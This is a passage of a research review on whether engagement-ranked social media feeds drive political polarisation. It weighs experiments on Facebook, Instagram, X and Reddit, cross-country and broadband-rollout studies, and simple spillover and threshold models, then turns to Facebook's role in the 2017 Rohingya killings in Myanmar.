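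The project published two more experiments in 2026. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) removed political ads from the feeds of some of its more than 60,000 participants across the two platforms for six weeks and found no detectable effects on political attitudes. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) cut posts from sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70% and also found no measurable effects. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation, points out in the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that this removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. Such a small change would be unlikely to alter how people felt about a political party.

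### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Meta changed the ranked feed while some of these experiments were running. Around the election, it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* says they aimed to slow the spread of viral content and increase the moderation of inflammatory posts. The control group in the chronological-feed experiment therefore had an unusual feed for part of the time, and Guess and colleagues did not report this.

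Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used another set of Meta's data to estimate the effect of the emergency measures. After election day, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% fall and were in force throughout the experiment, then without them the ranked feed would have contained about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed (0.591 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.78), so its advantage would have shrunk by almost half. The true correction is uncertain because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, and the public does not know when most of the measures began or what each one did.

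The implications for the results on polarisation are less clear. If the measures also made the ranked feed calmer, the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually mild ranked one and may have missed harm that ranking does in ordinary times. This objection is weaker for the deactivation experiment. Its participants returned to Facebook and Instagram the day after the election, so they were away mostly before the measures came in, and leaving still had little effect on how they felt about the parties.

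Critics also questioned Meta's role. Meta funded the chronological-feed study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, according to Courthouse News, but had no right to approve the results before publication. The lead academics had the final say on the analysis plan and the text. But Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* describes the company as closely involved in shaping the research questions and methods. The project's own independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission", whereas the later experiments did not depend on Meta's permission.

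### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that reordered X's "For You" feed before the user saw it (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four counted as hostile. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the researchers changed their feeds.

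The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, used X with the extension for ten days in the summer of 2024. Their feeds stayed the same for the first three days. After that, the researchers ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group.

- In the first experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. People in the treatment group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did.
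- In the second, with 529 people, it added about 11 hostile posts a day that matched the user's own political attitudes. The treatment group saw 23% more hostile posts than the control group.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the national trend. Both estimates are imprecise. The first could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and the second from 0.17 to 4.79. But the two experiments support each other, because the results would be unlikely to differ in the predicted directions by chance. About three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

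In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, by about 5 and 4 points on a 100-point scale. Those who saw more reported more anger and sadness, by similar amounts. The effects on mood had faded by the post-experiment survey, but the change in feelings about the other party was still measurable the day after the experiment ended.

The second experiment shows that people can grow colder towards their opponents when they see more hostile posts from their own side. Ranking by stated preferences may therefore do little to improve relations between the parties, because it barely changed how common attacks on opponents were when Milli and colleagues tested it.

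Neither experiment significantly changed how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. This conflicts with the evidence that attacks on the other side attract more engagement, although their definition of hostility was much stricter than a count of names and labels.

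The experiments show that hostile posts affect how people feel about the other party. The researchers changed the number of hostile posts directly instead of comparing X's ranking with an alternative, so the experiments don't measure how much the ranking contributes.

### Turning X's ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues made that comparison in the summer of 2023, when X users could choose between the ranked "For You" feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. They randomly assigned people to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about three quarters had previously used the ranked feed and one quarter the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of turning the ranking on separately from the effect of turning it off.

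Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved people's political opinions to the right. Among those who switched, 25% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively, and gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime. Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Turning the ranking off changed the same measure by only 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Neither switch changed affective polarisation.

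The effect may have gone only one way because of the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, X's ranking showed posts by political activists 27% more often and posts by news organisations 58% less often. People who turned the ranking on began to follow more conservative activists.

Gauthier and colleagues looked at what each person's chronological feed contained at the end of the study. For people who had spent seven weeks with the ranking, roughly 24% of the posts came from conservative accounts, compared with roughly 15% for people who had not, an increase of 9 percentage points, or 60%. People who turned the ranking off after using it for longer still followed the same accounts, so they continued to see many of the same people.

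Another possible explanation is that people who used the chronological feed before the study differed from the rest. They had actively chosen it, and they were on average older and more educated. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got the same result, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. There is also less evidence on what appeared in people's feeds at the end of the study than on their opinions, because only 599 participants provided feed data.

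Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, while Democrats hardly moved. If so, the ranking may have pushed the parties further apart on policy without making them dislike each other more, which would be ideological but not affective polarisation. The sample was too small to test this reliably. The direction of the shift may be specific to X in 2023. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the ranking promotes whatever political content is most engaging, which could lean another way in another country.

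### Five rankers over six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested alternatives to engagement ranking on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. Stray and colleagues took three rankers from a competition they held for researchers and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension altered the ranked feeds of desktop users. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including a control group whose feeds went through the same server and came back in their original order.

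The first ranker moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning. The second did the same and moved down toxic and outraged ones. The third replaced some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. The fourth replaced some political posts with ones that a language model predicted both sides would value. The fifth added stories from reliable news outlets across the political spectrum.

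With all five combined, the index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. This index covers thermometer ratings and how comfortable people are having friends in each party. The gap between ratings of the two parties fell by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. The gap usually grows by 0.6 degrees a year, so this would undo two and a half years of growth.

The results by ranker are as follows, with time in minutes a day and † for results that are significant at the 5% level.

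| Ranker | Affective polarisation (s.d.) | User experience (s.d.) | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise constructive posts | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Raise constructive posts, lower toxic ones | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenge stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Favour posts both sides value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
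| Add reliable news | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |

All five estimates for polarisation are negative, which supports the combined result. But the differences between the rankers are small compared with the margins of error, so we can't be confident which one works best. The two rankers with the worst effect on users' reported experiences both added posts from accounts that users didn't follow.

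Stray and colleagues report that time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day overall, while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 and time on Reddit by 0.20. These figures nearly match those they give elsewhere for the first two rankers combined, and a simple average across all five would put the rise on X at about 0.13 minutes. Either way, some rankers that made X less hostile or added other material did not drive users away, so X's own ranking may not be the best even for keeping people on the site.

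Feelings about the parties improved, but several other outcomes the researchers hoped to change did not. Support for partisan violence stayed the same, as did people's beliefs about how much their opponents supported it. Empathy with the other side, knowledge of the news and well-being did not change significantly either. Trust in people in general rose slightly, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

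The main result is fragile. The change of 1.5 degrees is significant only at the 10% level, and the data are compatible with anything from no change to a fall of about 3 degrees. Part of the narrowing seems to come from people feeling cooler towards their own party. When Stray and colleagues left out everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the changes began, the fall in the index shrank to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. The effect may depend largely on X, although the smaller sample also made it harder to detect.

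However, participants spent an average of only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms on their computers, and the extension could not change what they saw on their phones. Stray and colleagues argue that this limited exposure reduced the effect, and that a platform could apply a new ranking to everyone for as long as it liked. They contrast this with one-off attempts to reduce hostility, which change thermometer ratings by an average of 5.4 degrees, according to a meta-analysis by Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, but whose effects may not last.

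### The experiments side by side

The table lists the main experiments and what each found about affective polarisation.

| Study | Change | Participants | Length | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed | Facebook and Instagram users | 3 months | None detected |
| Meta's reshares experiment | Fewer reshared posts | Facebook users | 2020 election period | None detected |
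| Nyhan and colleagues | A third fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months | None detected |
| Allcott and colleagues | Account deactivated | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | 6 weeks, against 1 week | −0.03 s.d. on each, not significant |
| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues | 70% fewer posts from untrustworthy sources | Nearly 16,000 on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | None detected |
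| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts | 1,256 on X | 10 days, 7 of them with changed feeds | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking turned on or off | 4,965 on X | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankers | 9,386 on Facebook, X and Reddit | 6 months | −0.027 s.d., or 1.5 degrees on the party gap |

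### Why null and positive results can both be right

The two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarisation by 0.031 standard deviations and the new rankers reduced it by 0.027, yet Allcott and colleagues describe their effect as close to zero, while Stray and colleagues present theirs as a reduction. Much of the difference between these conclusions comes from statistical convention. Stray and colleagues had ten main outcomes but report the significance of each separately. Their result might not have been significant with the correction for multiple outcomes that Allcott and colleagues applied.

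A null result also depends on how small an effect the researchers could have detected. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each of their measures. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. An experiment with that limit might miss a change equal to several years of growth, and could easily miss one as small as the change in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

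The experiments also differed in what they changed. The audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues showed that a chronological feed still contains plenty of hostility. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, Quattrociocchi comments on the study by Piccardi and colleagues. He says experiments that only adjust the political leaning of what people see often do little, while those that target animosity have a measurable effect.

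In the audit, 46% of political tweets were hostile with the ranking and 38% without it, a reduction of about a sixth, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed 91% of the posts they counted as hostile. If the effect is proportional, a rough calculation suggests that switching to a chronological feed would warm people towards the other party by only about 0.4 degrees, too little for Gauthier and colleagues to detect. But the second experiment by Piccardi and colleagues suggests a larger effect. In that experiment, 23% more hostile posts made people 2.5 degrees colder, so turning the ranking on should make them around 2 degrees colder, which Gauthier and colleagues would have had a better chance of detecting. The difference in hostile content may therefore explain why they found no effect on affective polarisation, but perhaps not fully.

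Political posts made up about 7% of the median Facebook user's feed in 2020. They averaged 32% of the feeds of the X users whom Piccardi and colleagues studied, and a third of those political posts were hostile. If a third of political posts on Facebook were hostile too, they would make up only about 2% of a typical feed, compared with nearly 11% on X. Even a ranking that removed all of them would change little of most Facebook users' feeds.

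The experiments that turned a ranking off are harder to interpret because participants in the 2020 studies had often used ranked feeds for years. A few weeks without one would not undo the friendships, habits and lists of followed accounts they had built up. Stanford Graduate School of Business quotes one comment that the null results do not mean that "historically, social media didn't create polarization". The X experiment supports this argument for opinions on policy, but less so for affective polarisation, which did not change even when people turned the ranking on.

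These experiments have the same weakness as A/B tests, because they changed the feeds of individuals but not those of their friends or the people whose posts they read. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed the ranking for everyone, partly because people who are less polarised share less polarising material. Allcott and colleagues say only that removing a platform for many people at once could have different effects, for example on what news outlets cover.

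### Who took part and who dropped out

The participants were unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the deactivation study, and fewer than 20,000 were in the main sample. They were more liberal and more interested in politics than other users, so the researchers gave some people's answers more weight to correct for this. Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people to obtain their sample, and 62% of those in the sample were Democrats or leaned that way.

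Many participants also dropped out. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, about 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for a week and completed the first survey, and 3,739 answered the last one. By contrast, about 90% of the Facebook users in the deactivation study completed the survey after the election. Dropout biases a comparison mainly when the treatment causes it. Stray and colleagues found no sign of this, because people with each ranker answered the surveys at about the same rate as the control group. Dropout still makes the estimates less precise and leaves a sample of unusually patient people.

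Both experiments that found an effect used a browser extension, so they covered only social media use on computers. Most people use social media mainly on their phones. The effect could be larger there because people spend more time on their phones, but they may also react differently when scrolling quickly past posts on a small screen.

The American setting also limits the results. Thermometer ratings are easy to compare when there are only two parties. Most of these studies also took place when campaigns and news coverage were already shaping voters' opinions of the other side. A feed may add little in such a period, or people may be unusually sensitive to it. In countries with many parties, or where the main division is religious or ethnic, the same change to a feed could have quite different effects.

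## From small individual effects to a divided society

The experiments on real feeds changed people's feelings about the parties by a couple of degrees at most. Critics of engagement ranking make a much larger claim, that it has helped divide whole countries over many years. Researchers have tested this by comparing countries, age groups, and places that got fast internet at different times.

### Two and a half years of polarisation

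Stray and colleagues found that their rankers narrowed the gap between the parties by 1.5 degrees, which they equate with two and a half years of its usual growth of 0.6 degrees a year. This calculation doesn't show that feeds caused the growth.

Even if a different ranker reduces polarisation, engagement ranking may not have caused that polarisation. One of the two rankers with the clearest effects added news stories to the feed, and people who read the same stories in a newspaper might have changed just as much. To find out what engagement ranking contributes, researchers have to compare it with a feed that lacks it. Gauthier and colleagues made this comparison on X and found no change in affective polarisation.

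The calculation also compares a one-time change with a yearly rate. We have no reason to expect another six months of the same rankers to add another 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured the full effect on individual users, because people usually adjust to a new ranking within about three months. The 1.5-degree change is also only about 6% of the 26.8 degrees by which the American gap has grown since 1978.

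### Where and when polarisation grew

If engagement ranking were the main cause, affective polarisation should have risen wherever people use the big platforms, and mostly after those platforms appeared. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, by Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, combines 149 surveys from twelve wealthy democracies over roughly four decades. In countries with several parties, it averages people's ratings of the other parties, weighted by party size. The table shows the average yearly change, in degrees, in the gap between people's ratings of their own party and of other parties.

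| Country | Whole period | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.56 | +0.28 | +0.93 |
| Switzerland | +0.51 | +0.68 | +0.04 |
| France | +0.26 | +0.15 | +0.51 |
| Denmark | +0.21 | +0.17 | +0.34 |
| Canada | +0.15 | −0.01 | +0.47 |
| New Zealand | +0.14 | −0.27 | +0.34 |
| Japan | −0.03 | −0.23 | +0.66 |
| Australia | −0.05 | −0.47 | +0.05 |
| Britain | −0.11 | −0.20 | −0.01 |
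| Norway | −0.15 | −0.30 | +0.04 |
| Sweden | −0.30 | −0.53 | +0.34 |
| Germany | −0.37 | −0.46 | −0.24 |

Over the whole period, polarisation fell in six of the twelve countries, although internet use grew in all of them. Polarisation did not rise faster in countries where internet use or online news reading grew faster. Its clearest association was with elite polarisation, the distance between the parties' politicians. However, with only twelve countries, Boxell and colleagues could not separate the possible causes.

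The American rise also began long before social media. The fitted trends show the gap growing by about 6 degrees between 1978 and 2000 and by about 19 degrees over the next twenty years. Roughly a quarter of the increase therefore came before Facebook existed, and more came before it began ranking its feed by predicted engagement.

The last column gives some reason not to dismiss the internet as a cause. In every country except Switzerland, the trend was higher after 2000 than before, as we would expect if something new had reached all the rich democracies around the turn of the century. The internet fits that description, but so do other changes. Most of the later trends are also based on just three to seven surveys, and only the US and German trends differ clearly from zero. The German trend is negative, so a country can adopt the big platforms and still become less polarised.

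The pattern by age is harder to explain by feeds alone. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the same three economists combined eight measures of American polarisation, such as how rarely people split their votes between parties, into an index that had risen by 28% in twenty years. The index rose twice as much for people aged 65 and over as for people under 40, although the older group was only about a third as likely to use social media in 2016. If polarisation had grown in proportion to people's own use, the index would have risen a third as much for the older group as for the younger.

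Boxell and colleagues acknowledge that the internet could still be responsible in two ways. Older people might be far more susceptible to what they see online. Or young people's polarisation might spread to their elders, either directly or because politicians and news outlets take more extreme positions. They think these effects would have to be quite large for the internet to be the main cause.

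### When fast internet arrived

Some places got fast internet earlier than others for reasons that had little to do with politics. Most researchers who have used these differences as a natural experiment have found that the internet polarises people.

In *The Hostile Audience*, Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar (2017) used differences in American state laws on laying cables under public land to estimate how broadband access affects hostility between partisans. Strict laws made broadband more expensive to build, so fewer companies offered it. Comparing these laws with surveys from 2004 and 2008, they estimated that hostility would have been about 2 percentage points higher if every state had had the least restrictive laws. People with broadband also consumed far more partisan media than people with dial-up. Facebook did not yet rank its feed by predicted engagement in those years, so easy access to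 partisan material may be enough to raise hostility without engagement-driven ranking.

Melnikov (2023), in *Mobile Internet and Political Polarization*, used poll answers from 1.77 million Americans between 2008 and 2017 to study the arrival of 3G, the first mobile networks on which people could properly browse the web. After 3G reached an area, Democrats there became more liberal and Republicans more conservative. They also moved apart on abortion, gay marriage, health care and immigration.

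Melnikov found no sign of divergence before 3G arrived, as there might have been if phone companies had built first in places that were already dividing. He got similar results from a second test, which relied on companies building more slowly where lightning often damages equipment. The older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts, had no such effect.

Some of the mechanisms he found involve what people read. After 3G arrived, Republicans visited more websites known for misinformation, while Democrats read slightly more traditional news. People may have reached some of these sites through ranked feeds, but the study can't separate the effect of the feeds from that of everything else on a phone.

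Outside the United States, rollout studies have mostly measured trust in government and support for populists. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, by Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, covers 840,537 people in 116 countries. Approval of the government fell as 3G spread, but only where the internet was uncensored. Part of the reason was that people learned about real corruption, which is not really a harm. FREE Policy Briefs' *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (2021) also reports a more worrying finding from this research, that 3G helped populist parties in a study of 102 elections in 33 European democracies.

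Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, regard the findings from such natural experiments as relatively consistent and concerning. They also note that the method works only if the timing of the rollout was close to random and affected politics through the internet alone, and that the result applies only to people whose internet use changed because of the rollout. Comparing areas also misses anything that changed everywhere at once, such as the tone of national politicians, so it could understate the total effect.

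*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest review, covering 496 articles published up to September 2021. Most of the articles that measured polarisation linked it to greater use of digital media, as did most of the 24 articles with causal evidence. In one experiment, people who saw opposing views on Twitter became more polarised, but in another, people who saw news from the other side on Facebook for two months came to dislike their opponents less.

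A review by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found that most of the benefits, such as greater political participation and knowledge, appeared in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, while rising polarisation, populism and distrust were more pronounced in established democracies. Some of this difference may come from what researchers chose to study in each place. The review came out before Meta's large experiments on the 2020 election, which mostly found no effect, and only 13 of the 354 associations it compares came from preregistered research.

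*Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025) counted 1,309 papers on political polarisation that name a country in the title or abstract, and the overwhelming majority name the United States. In *Toward an integrated and globally equitable understanding of political polarization* (2026), Baronchelli, Quattrociocchi and their co-authors conclude that surprisingly little research firmly supports the common belief that the world is more divided than ever.

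### Hostility in thirty countries

For *Social media users experience more political hostility* (2026), Bor, Marie and colleagues surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries on six continents. They asked respondents how often in the past 30 days they had seen online content that ridiculed, cursed at, humiliated or harassed people like them. Respondents reported more of this in less democratic countries and in countries with greater economic inequality.

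In every country, people who said they were hostile online also said they were hostile face to face. *Is social media fuelling political polarisation*, written for The Conversation by a member of the team, reports a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. Hostile respondents also tended to score high on a questionnaire about taking extreme risks for money, power or prestige. In *Social media users tend to face more political hostility* (Dolan, 2026), Bor says the United States is "pretty typical for a high economic inequality country".

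These results make it unlikely that ranking explains the differences between countries, since the same few companies run the main platforms in many of them. But Bor and colleagues had no group of users without ranked feeds to compare, so ranking might still add the same amount of hostility everywhere, or add more where people are already in conflict. The article in The Conversation says that algorithms tend to promote hostile posts.

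The survey also relies on people's own reports at a single point in time, and hostile platforms could be weakening democracy rather than the reverse. It measures how much abuse people encounter, not how much they dislike the other side.

These findings and those of Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, who found more benefits in newer democracies, can both be true, because one study measures how much hostility there is and the other what changes when people use digital media. Someone who lives under a repressive government may face a lot of abuse online and still have no better place to read independent news or organise a protest. According to Dolan, people in less democratic countries are more likely to see social media as a means of liberation.

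An experiment in many countries would be better evidence of cause and effect. In *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) plan to have people in 23 countries cut their social media use for two weeks. They expect more than 8,000 participants and will measure attitudes towards other groups, exposure to online hostility, knowledge of the news and well-being. They will also test whether the effects vary with a country's income, inequality and democracy. The journal *Nature* accepted the design in principle before the main data collection, which was due to run throughout 2026. No results had appeared by early December. The team has withheld the results of its pilot with 894 people so that academics and the public can predict the outcome first.

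The experiment may not resolve much about polarisation. With about 350 people in each country, half of them cutting down on social media, a simple comparison within one country could reliably detect only effects of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. Combining all 23 countries would lower that limit to about 0.06, but leaving Facebook before the 2020 election reduced affective polarisation by only about 0.03. Using answers collected beforehand could make the estimates more precise. The experiment should be better at showing whether the effects of social media differ substantially between kinds of country.

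### How a small effect could grow or fade

Trial participants who cut down on social media still live among people who don't. In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) distinguishes the effect of one person quitting from the effect of a whole generation joining. Felton writes about teenagers' mental health, but the distinction applies to politics too. Users share content with non-users and influence their moods, and institutions adapt to everyone being online. Felton claims only that small results in trials do not rule these effects out, not that the effects are large.

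A simple formula shows how much spillovers would have to add:

total effect = d ÷ (1 − m)

Here d is the direct effect on each person, and m is how much someone's hostility rises when the average hostility around them rises by one degree. If m is 0.5, the total effect is twice the direct effect. Suppose, for illustration, that engagement ranking makes each person's gap 1.5 degrees wider. To explain the whole American increase of 26.8 degrees, spillovers would have to multiply that by about 18. This requires an m of 0.94, which means people would have to copy almost all of the hostility around them. A multiplier of two or three is easier to believe, and would make ranking a contributor but not the main cause.

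Spillovers can also work in the opposite direction. In Melnikov's data, people in Republican areas became more liberal after 3G arrived if people elsewhere in their county had read a lot of misinformation. He suggests they were reacting against their neighbours. In the formula, this would make m negative and the total effect smaller than the direct effect.

Feeds could have a larger effect through politicians, because each politician reaches so many people. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research that found a 23% rise in incivility among American politicians, partly because they learned from the positive feedback on uncivil posts. If feeds made politicians harsher and politicians then made voters more hostile, even people who never open a feed would become more hostile. This could explain why older Americans polarised so quickly.

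It would also fit the association between elite polarisation and public hostility, but that association has other explanations. Politicians may follow hostile voters, or may have moved apart for their own reasons. Boxell and colleagues mention the realignment of the parties in the American South after the civil rights era, which was at least partly a strategic choice by politicians and happened decades before social media feeds existed.

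The effect of repetition depends on how quickly each change wears off. Suppose a feed makes someone 0.1 degrees colder towards the other party every week. If 1% of the accumulated change fades each week, the total levels off at 0.1 ÷ 0.01 = 10 degrees. If 20% fades, it levels off at half a degree. The experiments are weak evidence that the change levels off fairly quickly, since six months of using new rankers changed feelings no more than ten days of seeing fewer hostile posts. But the two experiments changed different things, and participants in the longer one spent only a few minutes a day on the altered feeds.

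### Division that outlasts its cause

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also raise the possibility that polarisation might remain after its cause has gone. This is called hysteresis, which means that a system's state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. They compare it to a power grid that fails when demand is too high and does not restart when demand falls. Experiments in which people leave a platform for a few weeks could miss such lasting changes, just as taking long-time users off the language app Duolingo for a week would reveal little about what it had taught them.

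A made-up society shows how a threshold could produce this. Hostility runs from 0 to 100. Each year a fifth of it fades, ordinary politics adds 6 points, and feeds add a few more. Once hostility is above 50, politicians find that attacks on the other side win votes, and their attacks add another 6 points a year:

hostility next year = 0.8 × hostility now + 6 + feeds + (6 if hostility is above 50)

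Without feeds, hostility settles at 30. The table shows what happens if feeds arrive and later disappear.

| Points added by feeds each year | Level with feeds | Level after feeds disappear |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 | 30 |
| 5 | 85 | 60 |

If feeds add 3 points a year, hostility never reaches the threshold of 50 and the damage is reversible. If they add 5, hostility passes 50 in the eighth year, and politicians' attacks then push it up to 85. Removing the feeds at that point lowers it only to 60, because the attacks are enough to keep it above the threshold. Removing them in the seventh year would have returned hostility to 30. Once hostility has passed 50, getting it back below that level also requires ordinary politics to add less than 4 points a year instead of 6.

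If researchers took a few people off their feeds for a year, they would measure a fall of 3 points in the first case and 5 in the second. Both falls look modest, and the researchers could not tell from either one whether the society had passed the threshold.

There is little evidence that real societies behave like this. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue mainly by analogy. The best experimental support comes from an experiment on X, in which turning the ranking on changed people's political opinions and turning it off did not change them back. But that result concerns individuals' views on policy, and it may be due to the accounts they had started to follow. American polarisation sped up after 2000, as it would if society had passed a threshold, but it would also have sped up if the cause had simply grown stronger.

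Hostility has also fallen from higher levels in some countries. *Affective polarization across parties* (2020) describes a weak long-term decline in Germany and Sweden, with very large swings. This is evidence against the idea that every rise is permanent, though neither country may ever have reached a threshold beyond which it would be.

A proper test would have to change the feeds of whole communities and later change them back. Felton recommends trials that assign entire groups to the same treatment, which would at least capture how friends and neighbours influence one another. Such trials would still miss the influence of national politicians, who would keep writing for the feeds of people outside the trial.

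## What severe division does to a society

The fifth claim in the argument against engagement ranking is that severe division causes large-scale harm. It could lead armies, militias or mobs to attack people they have come to see as a threat. It could also weaken government, when voters forgive their own side for breaking the rules and politicians refuse to work with their opponents. Investigators have documented the worst violence in detail but disagree about what part feeds played in it. Research on weakened government relies mostly on surveys and comparisons between countries.

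### The killings in Myanmar

The Rohingya are a mainly Muslim minority in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group attacked a military base and up to 30 security posts, killing 12 members of the security forces. Within hours the army began an operation against hundreds of Rohingya villages. Soldiers shot fleeing villagers, raped women and girls, and locked people inside burning houses.

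The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) presents the findings of three experts whose team interviewed 875 victims and witnesses. The experts considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. By August 2018, nearly 725,000 people had fled to Bangladesh. The military operation destroyed at least 392 villages in whole or in part, 40% of all settlements in northern Rakhine. The experts called for senior generals to be prosecuted for genocide.

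The persecution was much older than Facebook. Since the 1960s Myanmar's rulers had tied citizenship to a list of "national races" that leaves out the Rohingya, and most of them became stateless. Officials restricted their travel, their marriages and the number of children they could have. In October 2016 the army answered a smaller attack with the same tactics it would use in 2017, and 87,000 people fled. The army flew soldiers from two divisions into Rakhine in early August 2017, before the attacks that supposedly provoked that year's operation, and local men received weapons. The mission concluded that commanders had planned the operation.

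Earlier violence in Myanmar suggests that organisers did not need a ranked feed to turn neighbours against each other. Most of the Rohingya and Buddhist Rakhine people the mission interviewed said the two groups had got on well before 2012. That year a political party, monks and officials campaigned against the Rohingya through publications, speeches, rallies and boycotts of Muslim shops. The attacks that followed killed at least 192 people and displaced more than 140,000. Facebook posts reportedly added to the tension, but very few people in the country were online at the time.

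In 2017 soldiers under orders did most of the killing. A feed could still have contributed by increasing public support for the army, encouraging the civilians who joined in, or frightening people who might have objected.

### What people posted, and what Facebook removed

In 2010 Myanmar had about one mobile phone subscription for every 100 people, and by 2016 it had 96. Shopkeepers often offered to set up a Facebook account for customers who bought a phone. By 2018 Facebook had around 20 million users there, and the UN fact-finding mission wrote that for most of them "Facebook is the Internet".

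Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) collects examples of what these users saw. A meteorologist with 1.5 million followers urged people to unite against a "common enemy" and secure the country's "west gate". His post drew 47,000 reactions and nearly 10,000 shares, and several commenters called for the "eradication" of the Rohingya. Min Aung Hlaing, the head of the army, wrote on 1 September 2017 that the country had "no Rohingya race". According to a New York Times investigation that Amnesty cites, hundreds of soldiers also secretly ran fake accounts and pages about news and celebrities, and filled them with inflammatory posts at peak viewing hours.

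Facebook did little to remove such material. In mid-2014 it had one Burmese-speaking moderator for the whole country. The mission's longer volume of findings, also published by the UN Human Rights Council, describes a post that called a human rights worker a "national traitor". People had shared it more than 1,000 times, and commenters wanted him dead. The investigators reported it four times, and each time Facebook replied that the post broke none of its rules. Facebook removed it several weeks later, after the mission contacted someone inside the company. Months afterwards, the mission found at least 16 copies still online.

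Some of the harmful material never went through a ranked feed. In early September 2017, Buddhists received chain messages on Facebook Messenger warning that Muslims would attack on 11 September, while Muslims received matching warnings about Buddhists. Local organisations reported that the messages led to at least three violent incidents. People forwarded the messages to each other, so a different ranking formula would not have stopped the messages from spreading.

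### The evidence on ranking

Facebook could have contributed by hosting hateful posts, failing to take them down, or showing them to more people than would otherwise have seen them. Only the last concerns ranking, and the first investigators hardly looked at it.

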